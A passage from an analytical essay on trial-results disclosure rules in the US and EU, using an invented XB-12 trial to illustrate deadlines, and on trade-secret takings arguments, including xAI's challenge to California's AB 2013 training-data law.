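| What ends the delay | Approval, or a withdrawn application | Approval, refusal, or a withdrawn application | The date the NIH sets |
| Longest delay | Two years from certification | Two years from certification | No fixed limit |

If a sponsor has put an investigator in charge of reporting, the investigator files the certification but relies on the sponsor for information about the product's future. The sponsor must also tell the investigator when the FDA approves the product or the company withdraws its application, since either event can start a 30-day deadline.

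The rule does not require anyone to check the certification before the delay begins. The sponsor names the product and indicates that the trial qualifies, and the department asks for nothing more. A sponsor that files a false statement risks civil or criminal penalties. But a company developing a new drug only has to state that it intends to continue development and "may at a future date" seek approval, and that statement would be very hard to disprove.

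The public entry shows that the results are delayed, but not why, or whether the sponsor certified the delay or received an extension. The department feared that more detail could reveal a company's unannounced plan to apply for a new use. It also rejected a suggestion to let the public appeal delays. The notice still lets readers distinguish permitted delays from missed deadlines. In March 2026, the FDA (2026) sent messages about missed deadlines to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Readers can also search the registry for later trials of the same drug. If there are none, the company may have dropped the drug or may still be planning the next study.

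Approval ends either kind of delay, and the sponsor then has 30 days to submit its results. Withdrawing an application ends the delay only if the company does not resubmit it within 210 days. The 30 days start then, so the results are due 240 days after the withdrawal.

If the FDA refuses to approve a new use, the sponsor must report the trial's results within 30 days of the FDA's letter. But the delay continues if the FDA refuses to approve a new product, because the department reasoned that a company may keep developing a drug after a refusal. The results can then stay unpublished until the two-year limit.

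The rule is less clear about abandoned drugs. In its commentary, the department advises a sponsor that gives up on a drug to report results as soon as practicable. But the regulation lists only approval and a withdrawn application as events that end the delay early. A sponsor that drops a drug before applying for approval has no application to withdraw, so its only fixed deadline is the two-year limit.

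The rule for new uses has another safeguard that the rule for new products lacks. A manufacturer that certifies one trial must also certify every other covered trial of the same use that it has to include in its application, so it cannot publish the favorable trials on time and delay the disappointing ones. The maker of a new drug can be selective in this way, but only while the certification lasts.

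### One trial under three outcomes

The invented breast cancer trial of XB-12, which measures its primary outcome at 24 weeks, shows how the dates work. The FDA has not approved XB-12 for any use. Patients take it with a hormone therapy that is already approved, but a trial that combines a new drug with an approved one can still qualify for the delay for initial approval, according to guidance from the National Library of Medicine.

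The first patient enrols on 1 March 2021. The company must register the trial by 22 March, and the NIH must publish the entry by 21 April. The last patient starts treatment on 13 January 2023 and has the 24-week scan on 30 June 2023, which is the primary completion date. If the company does not certify a delay, the results are due on 30 June 2024. In the second and third cases below, it certifies a delay on 1 June 2024, four weeks before that deadline.

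| What happens | Results due | Public by | Time from primary completion to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certification | 30 June 2024 | 30 July 2024 | 13 months |
| Certification, then approval on 10 January 2025 | 9 February 2025 | 11 March 2025 | 20 months |
| Certification, no approval | 1 June 2026 | 1 July 2026 | 36 months |

In the second case, doctors could prescribe XB-12 for up to 60 days before its results appeared in the registry. In the third case, the due date for the results would not change if the FDA refused approval on 10 January 2025. If XB-12 had already been on sale for another cancer, and the company had certified a new use, the results would have been due on 9 February 2025 after the same refusal. If the company instead applied for XB-12's first approval, withdrew the application on 1 February 2025 and did not resubmit it, the results would be due on 29 September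 2025.

The company can gain time by certifying late, because the two years run from the day it certifies, not from the original deadline. If it had certified on 1 August 2023, its results would have been due by 1 August 2025. If it waited until 29 June 2024, they would be due by 29 June 2026. Certifying early could even bring the deadline forward. If the FDA approved XB-12 on 2 October 2023 based on other trials, a company that had already certified would, according to the wording of eCFR, have to report by 1 November 2023, about eight months before its ordinary deadline.

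This has little effect on when results for the slower outcomes are due. The trial also measures survival at three years, and the last patient reaches that point on 13 January 2026. The survival results are due a year later, on 13 January 2027, in all three cases.

### Why the department kept the two-year limit

Congress had set the two-year limit for new uses, starting on the day of certification. The department had more freedom over new products. It considered allowing three years from the primary completion date regardless of when the sponsor certified, which would have removed the incentive to delay certification. It instead copied the rule for new uses so that both kinds of delay would have the same maximum.

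The Department of Health and Human Services expected a total of up to three years to address companies' concerns about confidentiality. In that time a company could decide whether to run another trial or apply for approval. If it ran another trial, it would probably have to register it, which would show competitors that it was still pursuing the drug. The company would also have a long head start on any rival that began work after reading the results. The department concluded that any competitive disadvantage remaining after three years was limited, and that the benefits to public health outweighed it.

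The argument is reasonable, but the department offered no measurements of how much a rival gains from a table of results or how long a head start lasts. The three-year limit also protects some trials much better than others. It may cover the FDA's entire review after a final phase 3 trial, but after a phase 2 trial it may run out before the next study ends, since phase 3 alone can take four years. The company would then have to publish its phase 2 results while its phase 3 trial was still running.

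Some commenters wanted sponsors to submit full results within 30 days of disclosing any results elsewhere. The department refused, which fits awkwardly with its concern for confidentiality. It noted that companies sometimes have to reveal results for other reasons, such as to comply with investor disclosure rules. A company can therefore announce that its trial succeeded and still use a certification to delay submitting the complete tables, including the data on harms.

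The department was stricter with researchers who wanted more time to publish in journals. Commenters asked for an extra year, or for a new kind of certification for academics. The department rejected both because the ICMJE had already stated that its journals would not treat results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov as prior publication.

### Extensions for good cause

A sponsor can request a good-cause extension, which does not depend on the product's commercial prospects. It must apply before its results are due, estimate when it will report them, and explain the reason for the delay in enough detail for the NIH to judge it. If the NIH refuses, the sponsor has 30 days to appeal. A sponsor can ask for more than one extension, and can use one to go beyond the two-year limit on a certified delay.

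In 2016 the department could think of only two situations that would generally qualify. In the first, publishing the primary outcome would spoil the rest of the trial. For instance, if the XB-12 results revealed which patients were taking the drug, doctors might assess them differently during the remaining follow-up. The sponsor would have to show that it had planned the later measurements in advance and that they would continue for more than a year after the primary completion date. The second situation was an emergency outside the sponsor's control, such as a natural disaster at a trial site. The department expected to allow an initial delay of up to six months in such cases.

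Waiting for a journal to publish an article would not justify a delay. Neither would a general statement that the analysis was taking too long, or the departure of a key staff member, which a sponsor should plan for.

### Sealed registrations for devices

Congress gave device makers something close to the escrow arrangement that WHO had denied to drug companies. The maker of a new device must register its trial within the same 21 days, but the NIH normally keeps the entry private until the FDA approves or clears the device. (Clearance is a simpler route for devices substantially equivalent to one already on sale.) The NIH then has 30 days to publish the entry. Since 2017, sponsors have been able to let the NIH publish sooner.

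The department also widened the group of trials that qualify. Its draft had treated only the first cleared device of each type as new. Some commenters wanted every clearance to count as a first clearance, apparently because they feared that early results would help competitors develop similar devices faster and more cheaply. The department compromised by treating each manufacturer's own device as new until the FDA first clears it, so more device registrations stay sealed.

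If the descriptive details of a device trial became public only on approval, the trials of failed devices would stay hidden forever, which was also the main weakness of the escrow proposals for drugs. The 2016 extension to unapproved products largely solved this problem by requiring device makers to report results even if the FDA never approves the device. Because results make little sense without a description of the trial, the rule requires sponsors to release most of the same details with the results, including the purpose, design and outcome measures.

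If XB-12 were a new device with the same dates, and its maker certified a delay but never won approval, the public might not learn of the trial until 1 July 2026, five years and four months after the first patient enrolled. The drug's entry would have been public within 51 days.

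## Europe's seven-year deferrals and their removal

From January 2022, the European Union let sponsors keep a trial's protocol private for up to seven years after the trial ended, the longest delay allowed by any major regulator. Most sponsors seem to have used the option, but the software could not handle it reliably. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which runs the EU's trial database, abolished the option in June 2024. The public now sees most protocols as soon as a trial is authorised, but far fewer documents overall.

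### Public unless an exception applies

EU Regulation 536/2014 covers drug trials, including phase 1 trials, in the EU and the wider European Economic Area. A sponsor needs permission from each country where it wants to run a trial, and requests it through a single database, the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS). CTIS opened on 31 January 2022 and became compulsory for new trials a year later.

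EMA's *Appendix, on disclosure rules* (2015) explains which information the Regulation makes public and which it keeps private. Article 81 makes the whole database public, except that authorities may withhold information to protect personal data, commercially confidential information, their discussions with each other about an application, or their supervision of trials. The commercial exception depends partly on whether the drug is already approved, and it does not apply when there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Information normally becomes public only after a country has decided on the application.

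Sponsors must submit a summary of results, with a version for lay readers, within 12 months of the trial's end. A company that uses the trial to seek approval must also submit its clinical study report, a much fuller account, within 30 days of the approval decision or of withdrawing its application. Sponsors also have a practical reason to register early, because the Regulation bars them from using data from a recent trial to support an application for a new trial unless a public registry listed the earlier one before it started.

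The Regulation did not define precisely which information was commercially confidential, or how long it would remain so. EMA's 2015 rules defined it as information that is not public and whose release may undermine the sponsor's legitimate economic interest. Universities as well as companies could claim this interest, since a trial might help them win research grants. EMA expected 4,000 to 5,000 applications a year, so it wanted software to apply the rules automatically. The agency sorted trials into three categories and set a maximum deferral for each kind of information.

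| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials covered | Phase 1, and tests of whether a copy matches the original drug | Phases 2 and 3 | Phase 4, and low-risk trials of approved drugs |
| Main description, including treatment, outcomes and sample size | Until the results summary is public | No deferral | No deferral |
| Protocol | 7 years | 5 years | Until the results summary is public |
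| Information sheet for participants | 7 years | 5 years | No deferral |
| Safety and efficacy documents on the drug | 7 years | 5 years | Until the results summary is public |
| Results summary | 30 months | No deferral (due at 12 months) | No deferral (due at 12 months) |

All these periods ran from the end of the trial. The five- and seven-year deferrals ended sooner if the authorities decided on an application for approval that used the trial, or if the company withdrew that application. Sponsors of category 1 trials that included children could not defer the description or the results. Manufacturing details stayed secret permanently in every category.

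EMA chose five years because that was half the average time needed to develop a new medicine, which is about ten years. It allowed seven years for category 1 because those trials often start earlier and finish faster. The extra 18 months for category 1 results came from an international treaty under which patent offices keep an application private for that long. This delay partly answered the biotechnology industry's worry that an early registry entry could spoil a later patent.

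The fixed limits also avoided the main weakness of the 2005 escrow proposals, because the documents on drugs that companies dropped would still have come out eventually. EMA noted that companies drop about 80% of the drugs they test in people.

If the XB-12 breast cancer trial had run under these rules, with the same intervals between its stages, the company could have kept the protocol private until almost ten years after the first patient enrolled. The five-year deferral would have begun only after the last patient's three-year survival check. Readers would have seen the treatment, outcomes and sample size from the start, so they could have caught a switched primary outcome but not a changed method of analysis. For an adult phase 1 trial, a company could hide even those items. EMA's example of what the public might see was "bioequivalence in 24 healthy volunteers", alongside the sponsor's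 name, the trial sites and some dates.

### How sponsors used the option

In 2015 the European drug companies' federation warned EMA that it might build an overly complicated system (EFPIA, 2015). The first-year *EU CTR Update* from PHUSE, an association of clinical data specialists, describes problems that began within six months of the launch. In July 2022 EMA learned that its public website was showing material from trials with agreed deferrals, including the authorities' questions, the sponsors' answers and assessment reports. EMA turned off the search function for most of August while it checked the affected trials. It also stopped publishing any newly decided trial that had a deferral of any kind, so the public saw nothing of these trials even if the sponsor had asked to delay only the protocol.

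EMA never published a full count of deferrals. Its *Key performance indicators (KPIs) to monitor the European clinical trials environment* (2022) recorded deferred protocols for eight trials decided in September 2022. By February 2023, the agency had suspended the count until it could repair the software.

The number of trials missing from the website gives a rough measure of how often sponsors used deferrals. At the end of 2022 the website showed about 90 of the 214 trials that had received a decision. PHUSE's *EU CTR Update* for the second year reports that authorities had authorised 1,806 trials by the end of 2023, but the website showed only 200 on 9 February 2024. If all the others were missing because of a deferral, sponsors had deferred almost nine trials out of ten. The true share could be lower, because some trials may have been missing for other reasons, or higher, because some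 of the visible trials dated from before the August 2022 precaution and may also have had deferrals.

In 2005, companies assured WHO that they would seldom delay disclosing sensitive items. The European figures suggest that sponsors will routinely delay disclosure if doing so has no downside for them, although Europe's deferral option covered many more documents than the five items disputed in 2005.

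Many sponsors may have used deferrals without having valuable secrets to protect. Companies sponsored 1,042 of the 1,806 authorised trials, so even if all of those had deferrals, more than 560 of the missing trials belonged to universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors, which seldom have a product to protect. EMA had introduced deferrals partly to spare sponsors the work of blacking out confidential passages, and many may have chosen them for that reason.

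The authorities did little to limit deferrals. Sponsors of phase 2 and phase 3 trials did not have to justify theirs in CTIS. PHUSE concluded from the trials visible before August 2022 and from sponsors' accounts that countries had granted most requests, if not all, and had not pressed for shorter periods. The American certification of delay likewise takes effect without anyone checking it first.

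Deferrals also protected companies less than their length suggested. ACRO (2023), which represents contract research companies, complained that each deferral applied to only one trial, even if several trials shared the same documents. Sponsors usually write one investigator's brochure for each drug, summarising what they know about it for the doctors who run the trials. If one trial of a drug had a seven-year deferral and another had a shorter one, the brochure could become public when the shorter one ended.

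### What sponsors and critics asked for

The EMA held a public consultation from 3 May to 28 June 2023 and received 204 responses. *How the new CTIS transparency rules may impact a Sponsor’s document redaction*, by a medical writer at the contract research company Parexel, summarises them. Sponsors and contract research companies made up more than 55% of respondents and tended to favour keeping deferrals. Patients saw no compelling reason to keep them, and some thought deferrals harmed safety and trust.

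Sponsors, including academic ones, overwhelmingly doubted that redaction alone would protect confidential information. But more than half of the contract research companies, which often prepare trial documents for sponsors, thought it would. A large late-phase trial can involve 300 to 500 documents, which sponsors have to prepare to tight deadlines. Some sponsors warned that such complex and extensive disclosure rules might drive trials out of the EU.

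The International Society of Drug Bulletins, a network of independent publications about medicines, asked for much more openness in its response, *Public consultation on the transparency rules* (2023). It wanted every protocol made public at authorisation and all results within 12 months of a trial's end, whatever the trial's category. It would have allowed deferrals only in exceptional cases, after a national authority had examined the reasons in depth. It accepted redaction if sponsors could show that disclosure might harm their commercial interests and if the remaining text still made sense.

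Neither side got everything it wanted. EMA's *Revised CTIS Transparency Rules* (2023) concluded that deferrals were complex to manage and created data security problems. EMA also thought it was publishing too much. The public website mixed useful documents with optional attachments that repeated the application form, and heavily redacted documents were of little use. The agency decided to remove deferrals and publish only the documents that mattered most to patients and researchers.

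### Earlier publication of less material

The new rules took effect on 18 June 2024. They keep the three categories but replace the sponsor's choice with a fixed timetable.

| | Phase 1 and similar trials, adults only | Phase 1 and similar trials that include children | Phase 2, 3 and 4 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts, such as disease, sponsor and sites | At the first country's decision | At the first country's decision | At the first country's decision |
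| Other form fields, such as treatment and outcomes | 30 months after the trial ends | At the first country's decision, except dose details | At the first country's decision |
| Protocol | 30 months after the trial ends | With the results | At the first country's decision |
| Information sheet and consent form | Never | Never | At each country's decision |
| Results summary | 30 months after the trial ends | When submitted | When submitted |

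Trials that combine phases 1 and 2 follow the last column, except that their dose details stay private until 30 months after the trial ends.

The largest gain is in phase 2 and 3 trials, where readers get the protocol at the start instead of up to five years after the trial ends. In return, they have lost access to many other documents, most of which the 2015 rules would have released eventually. EMA's *CTIS Bitesize Talk* (2024) lists what the public website never shows, including the authorities' questions to sponsors and the sponsors' replies. The authorities' assessment reports, the investigator's brochure and the technical dossier on the drug also stay private. Readers can therefore see a sponsor's plan but not which parts of it worried the regulators. Anyone can still ask EMA for a particular document under the EU's general law on access to documents.

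Some results may also come out later than before. The 2015 rules required publication of a summary 12 months after any analysis that the protocol planned before the end of the trial. PHUSE lists these interim summaries among the documents that are no longer published. In the XB-12 example, the old rules would have put a summary of the 24-week results on the website a year after the analysis. Under the new rules, those results may not appear until the final summary, about two and a half years later, unless an application for approval leads to earlier publication of the clinical study report. The ordinary American deadline has no such gap, because it runs from the primary completion date.

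Adult phase 1 trials kept substantial protection from disclosure. Their protocols are now published after 30 months instead of up to seven years, but some are published later than they would have been before, according to the law firm analysis published by JD Supra (2023). Under the old rules, a protocol was published when the trial was authorised unless the sponsor asked for a deferral. Now the delay applies to every such trial, even if the sponsor doesn't want it. The withheld information includes the treatment and the outcomes, which WHO insisted in 2006 must be public from registration. EMA nevertheless maintains that its rules fully meet WHO's data requirements.

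On the first day after the switch, the public could search about 4,000 trials, compared with 200 that February, according to EMA's *Faster access to clinical trial information in Europe*. But according to EMA's *CTIS newsflash* (2024), the website would not publish documents from applications submitted before the change, even those the old website had already shown, unless the sponsor later submitted a suitable modification to the trial. If a sponsor had deferred its protocol until 2029 and then finished the trial without such a modification, the website may never publish that protocol.

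Sponsors can still redact protocols, and redaction matters more now that deferrals have been removed. They upload one version for regulators and another, with confidential passages blacked out, for the public. *EMA Adopts Revised CTIS Transparency Rules*, from the law firm Cooley, notes that many sponsors had relied on deferrals and redacted very little. A protocol published at the start of a trial may therefore be more heavily redacted than one published years later. The trade publication Citeline found whole pages blacked out in CTIS and reported concerns, in *Sponsors Under Fire For Excessive Data Redactions & Deferrals*, that national authorities seldom objected.

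Sponsors cannot redact fields in the application form, but PHUSE reports that they may enter dummy data if a dose is commercially confidential. Dummy data could mislead a reader more than a blank would. When the new rules began, EMA suspended publication of the fields that give a product's strength because the parties were still discussing whether these were confidential.

### Why the effect on competition is still unknown

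EMA withdrew deferrals mainly because they were difficult to run. Its account of the consultation does not estimate how much early disclosure had cost any company or report whether the accidental releases of 2022 helped a competitor. EMA still addressed some of the companies' concerns by keeping a delay for early trials and no longer publishing the most sensitive documents. The reversal is therefore better evidence about the administration of deferrals than about the commercial harm of early disclosure. A regulator that lets sponsors choose their own delays has to track each document's release date, and a software fault can expose information it promised to keep confidential.

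The new rules have been in force for less than two and a half years, which is too short to see most commercial effects. A company that read a rival's protocol in the summer of 2024 and designed a competing phase 3 trial would probably still be running it. The 30-month delay has not yet ended for any adult phase 1 trial submitted under the new rules. Even for a trial submitted and completed on the first day, the remaining details would not be due until 18 December 2026.

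The number of trials in Europe will not answer the question either. Parexel says that EMA had acknowledged a decline in trial registrations before it changed the rules, so a further fall might have other causes. A rise in CTIS entries could also mislead, because sponsors had to move older trials into the system if they expected them to continue beyond 30 January 2025.

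## Whether forced disclosure takes trade secrets

Companies that failed to persuade a regulator to keep trial information private could instead argue that publishing it would take their property. Some commenters made this argument before the Department of Health and Human Services issued its 2016 Final Rule on trial results, and Elon Musk's xAI is now making it in court against a California law on AI training data. The argument has rarely succeeded, partly because companies have rarely identified a secret they would lose. But the Supreme Court has accepted that trade secrets can be property, and a company's chances depend heavily on the disclosure rules in force when it invested.

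### The argument and its precedents

Applied to trial results, the argument has four steps:

1. Unpublished results are trade secrets. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret.
2. Trade secrets are property. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation.
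3. Publication destroys a trade secret. A patent remains valid after everyone has read it, but a secret does not.
4. The government must therefore keep the results private or pay for them.

The main precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) test data to register its pesticides. Congress changed the rules on such data twice, and the Court's decision on whether there was a taking depended on which rules were in force when Monsanto submitted the data.

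| When Monsanto filed the data | What the law said about secrecy | Whether use or disclosure could be a taking |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | It gave no clear promise | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | It promised confidentiality for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | It set out how the EPA could use and disclose the data | No |

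Even for the middle period, the Court did not stop the EPA from using the data. Monsanto first had to seek payment through arbitration, and could then sue the federal government if the award was too low. When owners can seek payment, a takings claim usually leads to compensation rather than a ban on publication.

A regulator can take a trade secret even without publishing it. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, notes that the EPA also could not use data filed under a promise of secrecy to approve generic competitors unless it compensated the original applicant.

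Objectors have a better precedent in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), which concerned a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients. A federal appeals court struck the law down because it gave the companies no way to claim compensation. According to Musser, no other court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought disclosure destroyed the property completely, which would make it a taking regardless of its purpose. The other weighed the companies' loss against the state's reasons and found for the companies.

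### The health department's answer

Some opponents of the Final Rule relied on the Trade Secrets Act, a federal law that bars government employees from releasing companies' confidential information. In response, the Department of Health and Human Services cited *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), in which the Supreme Court held that the ban does not apply if a statute or valid regulation authorises the release. The regulations in *Chrysler* failed because they did not rest on a suitable grant of power from Congress. The department had such a grant, because the 2007 law directed it to decide by regulation whether to require results for unapproved products.

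The department also answered two related objections. It said that the Freedom of Information Act allows agencies to withhold trade secrets when someone requests them, but does not forbid publication under another law. It also said that the FDA's own confidentiality rules did not apply, because sponsors send their results to the NIH.

A law can authorise publication and still take property, so the department had to answer the constitutional claim separately. It doubted that the results were trade secrets. Sponsors report summary tables rather than individual patients' records, and no commenter had pointed to specific results that met the legal definition.

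The department then assumed that some results might qualify, and applied the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). In that case the owners of Grand Central Terminal claimed compensation because the city would not let them build an office tower above the station, and they lost. Courts that use the test weigh three factors, which the department answered as follows:

- **Expectations.** A court asks whether the owner invested in the reasonable belief that the government would leave the property alone. The department said that drug and device makers could not reasonably expect secrecy, because their field was highly regulated and people had argued publicly about trial results for years. Congress had also raised the possibility of publication in 2007.
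- **Economic impact.** The department pointed again to the lack of specific examples in the comments.
- **The character of the government's action.** A physical seizure counts heavily against the government, and a general rule that serves the public counts in its favour. The department pointed to the benefits for public health, including evidence that selective publication could mislead doctors about serious side effects.

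The regulator's answer on economic impact is the weakest, because it relies only on the commenters' silence. Its answer on public benefit is much stronger, given what happened with paroxetine. But the regulator was defending its own rule, and a court might weigh the factors differently.

### Why notice mattered

The department's best argument was that companies had received ample warning. A company that knows, before it pays for a trial, that the government may publish the results can apply for patents earlier, choose a different drug or decide not to run the trial. If it goes ahead, it has little ground to complain that the government upset its plans.

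Companies had more than nine years' notice between the 2007 law and the start of the rule in January 2017, and from November 2014 they could read the department's proposal to include unapproved products. A company that enrolled its first patient in early 2013 and collected its last primary outcome data in February 2017 knew at the start that the department might require results, but not that it would. A company that started the same trial in 2015 could have read the proposal first. The rule also exempted earlier trials of unapproved products, so very few companies could say they had finished their main work under one set of rules and then had to publish under another.

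If an announcement were enough to defeat a company's expectations, a government could take any secret by announcing its intention first. In *Monsanto*, the Court partly guarded against this by treating notice as necessary but not sufficient. It accepted disclosure of data filed after 1978 because the company knew the conditions, the conditions were rationally related to a legitimate public purpose, and the company received a valuable registration in return.

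In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, relied on similar reasoning in a case about an Oregon law that required drug manufacturers to explain their prices to the state. The industry's trade association claimed that the law took trade secrets. The court held that manufacturers had no reasonable expectation of secrecy because they had chosen to work in a highly regulated industry.

xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) urged the Supreme Court to review that decision. It argued that pesticide makers had also worked under heavy regulation for decades, and that the Court had nevertheless protected their expectations in *Monsanto*. This is true only of the data they filed while the statute promised secrecy. For the data filed before 1972, the Court treated regulation and public concern as reasons why Monsanto should have foreseen disclosure. *Philip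 Morris* supports xAI better, since the tobacco companies won even though their industry was under intense public scrutiny.

### Who must prove harm in Europe

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar conflict in two cases on 22 January 2020. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA*, the company wanted to block release of its clinical study report on Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. *MSD Animal Health v EMA* concerned toxicology reports on Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs. Both products were already approved. Outsiders had requested the reports under the EU's general law on access to documents, and EMA had decided to release them with some passages blacked out.

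The companies wanted the court to treat such reports as entirely confidential unless someone showed otherwise. Gerard Hogan, the advocate general who advised the court, had largely agreed with them. The court ruled for EMA, holding that the agency may presume that a whole class of documents is confidential but does not have to.

Under these rulings, a company that wants particular material kept secret must explain, while EMA is still considering the request, how its release would specifically and actually harm the company's commercial interests. The harm must be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical. Even if the company shows this, an overriding public interest can justify release.

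The main question in Europe is therefore whether the authority may release a genuine secret, while in the United States it is often whether the government must pay for releasing it. A company with only a general claim is likely to lose under either system. But the two European cases were about approved products, whose makers had less to fear from competitors seeing the information early. A company with a drug still in phase 2 might be able to show a more specific harm.

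### California's law on training data

California's AB 2013, signed in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data that covers 12 topics. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) lists some of them, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether and why it cleaned the data. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 but applies to systems released since 1 January 2022. It exempts some security, aviation and defence systems, but has no exemption for trade secrets.

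xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in January, the company asked the court to block enforcement against it while the case continued. It claimed trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods for cleaning and refining them. To show why a source might be valuable, it gave the example of legal data. Most developers might use the courts' own websites, but one that found useful material somewhere less obvious could train a better model. If it had to name that source, competitors would go and get the same data.

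xAI made two arguments that the law takes its trade secrets. The more ambitious one was that publication is a taking in itself (a per se taking), because the right to exclude others is the essence of a trade secret and publication removes it completely. A court that accepted this argument would not need to weigh the public benefit, but the Ninth Circuit had rejected this approach for trade secrets in the Oregon case. Alternatively, xAI argued under the *Penn Central* factors that it had no warning of the law when it invested, that rivals would copy its methods, and that consumers would gain almost nothing from the information.

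In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) doubted that a summary would reveal anything so valuable. If xAI has invented a clever way to filter data, it can state that it filters its data without describing the method. OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries. xAI posted a limited disclosure as a precaution and told the court that the disclosure gave away no trade secrets. If that disclosure satisfies the law, xAI loses no trade secrets by complying, so its claim depends on California requiring more.

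Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* quotes his ruling that xAI was "not likely to succeed" on its takings claim as pleaded. Bernal accepted that details of datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but found xAI's account too general and abstract. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he still saw a "distinct possibility" that the company would win.

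The health department found much the same failing in the comments on its rule. But a company in court has less excuse for vagueness than one writing a public comment, because it can ask to file the details under seal. xAI's motion cited court orders that protected AI training data in other lawsuits.

xAI also claimed that AB 2013 is too vague and that it violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* considers the speech claim the greater threat to other transparency laws. xAI wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which few laws survive. Bernal applied an intermediate test and found that xAI was unlikely to succeed under it. If the appeal judges chose strict scrutiny, companies could use their decision against many other disclosure laws, whether or not the information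 was secret. A ruling for xAI on trade secrets would probably have a narrower effect.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, Popular AI reports. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The appeal concerns only whether to block enforcement of AB 2013 for now. Bernal has paused the main case until the appeal is over, so no court has finally decided whether the law takes trade secrets. Developers must comply with it in the meantime.

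### How much notice AI developers have had

AI developers have had much less warning than drug companies had. AB 2013 took effect about 15 months after the governor signed it, and it reaches back to models that developers had released before anyone introduced the bill. xAI's own models show how the position changed:

| Model | Public release | Status of AB 2013 at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | Not yet introduced |
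| Grok-2 | August 2024 | Introduced in January 2024, not yet signed |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | Signed, not yet in force |
| Grok-4 | July 2025 | Signed, not yet in force |

xAI's claim to have had no notice is strongest for Grok-1. For Grok-4 it is weak, except for any data that the company gathered earlier and used again. By July 2025 the company had known the law's requirements for ten months and could have planned accordingly.

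California, like the health department, argues that the company should have seen regulation coming. In a court filing that xAI quotes, the state says that although generative AI is new, the company "should have expected that it would face increased regulatory scrutiny". Hattingh supports this argument by pointing out that California already requires disclosures about products such as cookware, cleaning products and pesticides, and that no established practice protected summaries of AI training data. Hattingh adds that the rules for AI were only starting to take shape when xAI began work in 2023, so the company could not reasonably assume that none would follow.

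These arguments show that some regulation was foreseeable, but not that xAI should have foreseen this particular disclosure. The drug industry had worked under detailed federal regulation for decades, and a statute had named trial results as something the government might publish. An AI company in early 2023 had no comparable warning about its datasets. If an industry's novelty alone counted as notice, its first companies would have almost no protection.

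AI developers may also have more to lose from disclosure than drug companies, which usually still have a patent on the molecule after publishing their results. Musser explains that much of AI developers' progress comes from better data, more computing power and practical know-how, which patents and copyright rarely protect. Musser adds that even general information about how a developer collects data can help an attacker plant manipulated material in the next model's training data.

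These points apply mainly to how developers build their models, whereas capability disclosure covers what the finished models can do. In its motion, xAI told the court that reports on a model's performance are far more useful to consumers than details of its training data, and that it publishes such reports itself. It also complained that AB 2013 does not make developers warn the public of dangers. After making these arguments, xAI would find it harder to claim that the public gains nothing from performance reports. A test result can still help a competitor, though, by showing that something is possible or by revealing a weakness.

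Lawmakers can also largely avoid the problem of retroactive disclosure by covering only models that developers begin training after a law passes. The public would lose less from exempting existing models than from exempting existing drugs, because developers replace their models quickly. For example, xAI released four generations of Grok in 20 months.

### Whether confidential filing avoids the problem

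A law could instead require developers to report capabilities to a regulator that keeps the reports private. Most of the takings objection would not apply while the reports stay sealed, because competitors would not learn the secret and it would keep its value. Hattingh acknowledges that such controlled disclosure might meet some of the public's interest in training data.

The takings objection returns if the regulator later wants to publish the report. *Monsanto* suggests that the worst design is an unqualified promise of secrecy that the government later breaks. An escrow law should state, before a developer files anything, when or on what event the report will become public. It should also give the regulator clear authority to release the report, because the Trade Secrets Act prohibits federal officials from disclosing trade secrets without legal authorization. The American rule on sealed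 registrations for new medical devices already works roughly this way.

Musser suggests that lawmakers decline to promise secrecy when they require a filing in exchange for a benefit, such as a licence to operate a model. This copies the bargain the Court accepted for pesticide data filed after 1978. Some scholars think this approach would defeat any takings claim. Others reply that the government may not make a company give up its property to get a licence.

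It is also less clear what AI developers receive in exchange for disclosure. Monsanto received permission to sell a pesticide, but AB 2013 does not offer developers a licence in return for their summaries. California can argue that access to its market is enough of a benefit. Hattingh considers this argument much weaker for models already released, because their developers can no longer choose to stay out of that market.

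A regulator that keeps reports sealed would still have to handle them carefully. If it used one developer's confidential test data to approve a rival's model, it might repeat what the EPA did with Monsanto's data. It could also publish reports by accident, as the EMA did in 2022. Secrecy would not necessarily answer the First Amendment claim, because a company can object to having to write a report at all, whoever reads it.

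Lawmakers who want to publish sensitive details could reduce the risk by offering a way to claim compensation. The Supreme Court accepted arbitration for pesticide data, and Musser thinks a court would be unlikely to strike down an entire AI law that included a similar procedure. Governments also have more freedom to act without paying compensation in an emergency or to protect public health. That exception would fit a warning that a model can help someone make a biological weapon much better than it would fit a list of datasets, but courts have not yet decided whether it covers either.

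## Evidence on whether early disclosure helped competitors

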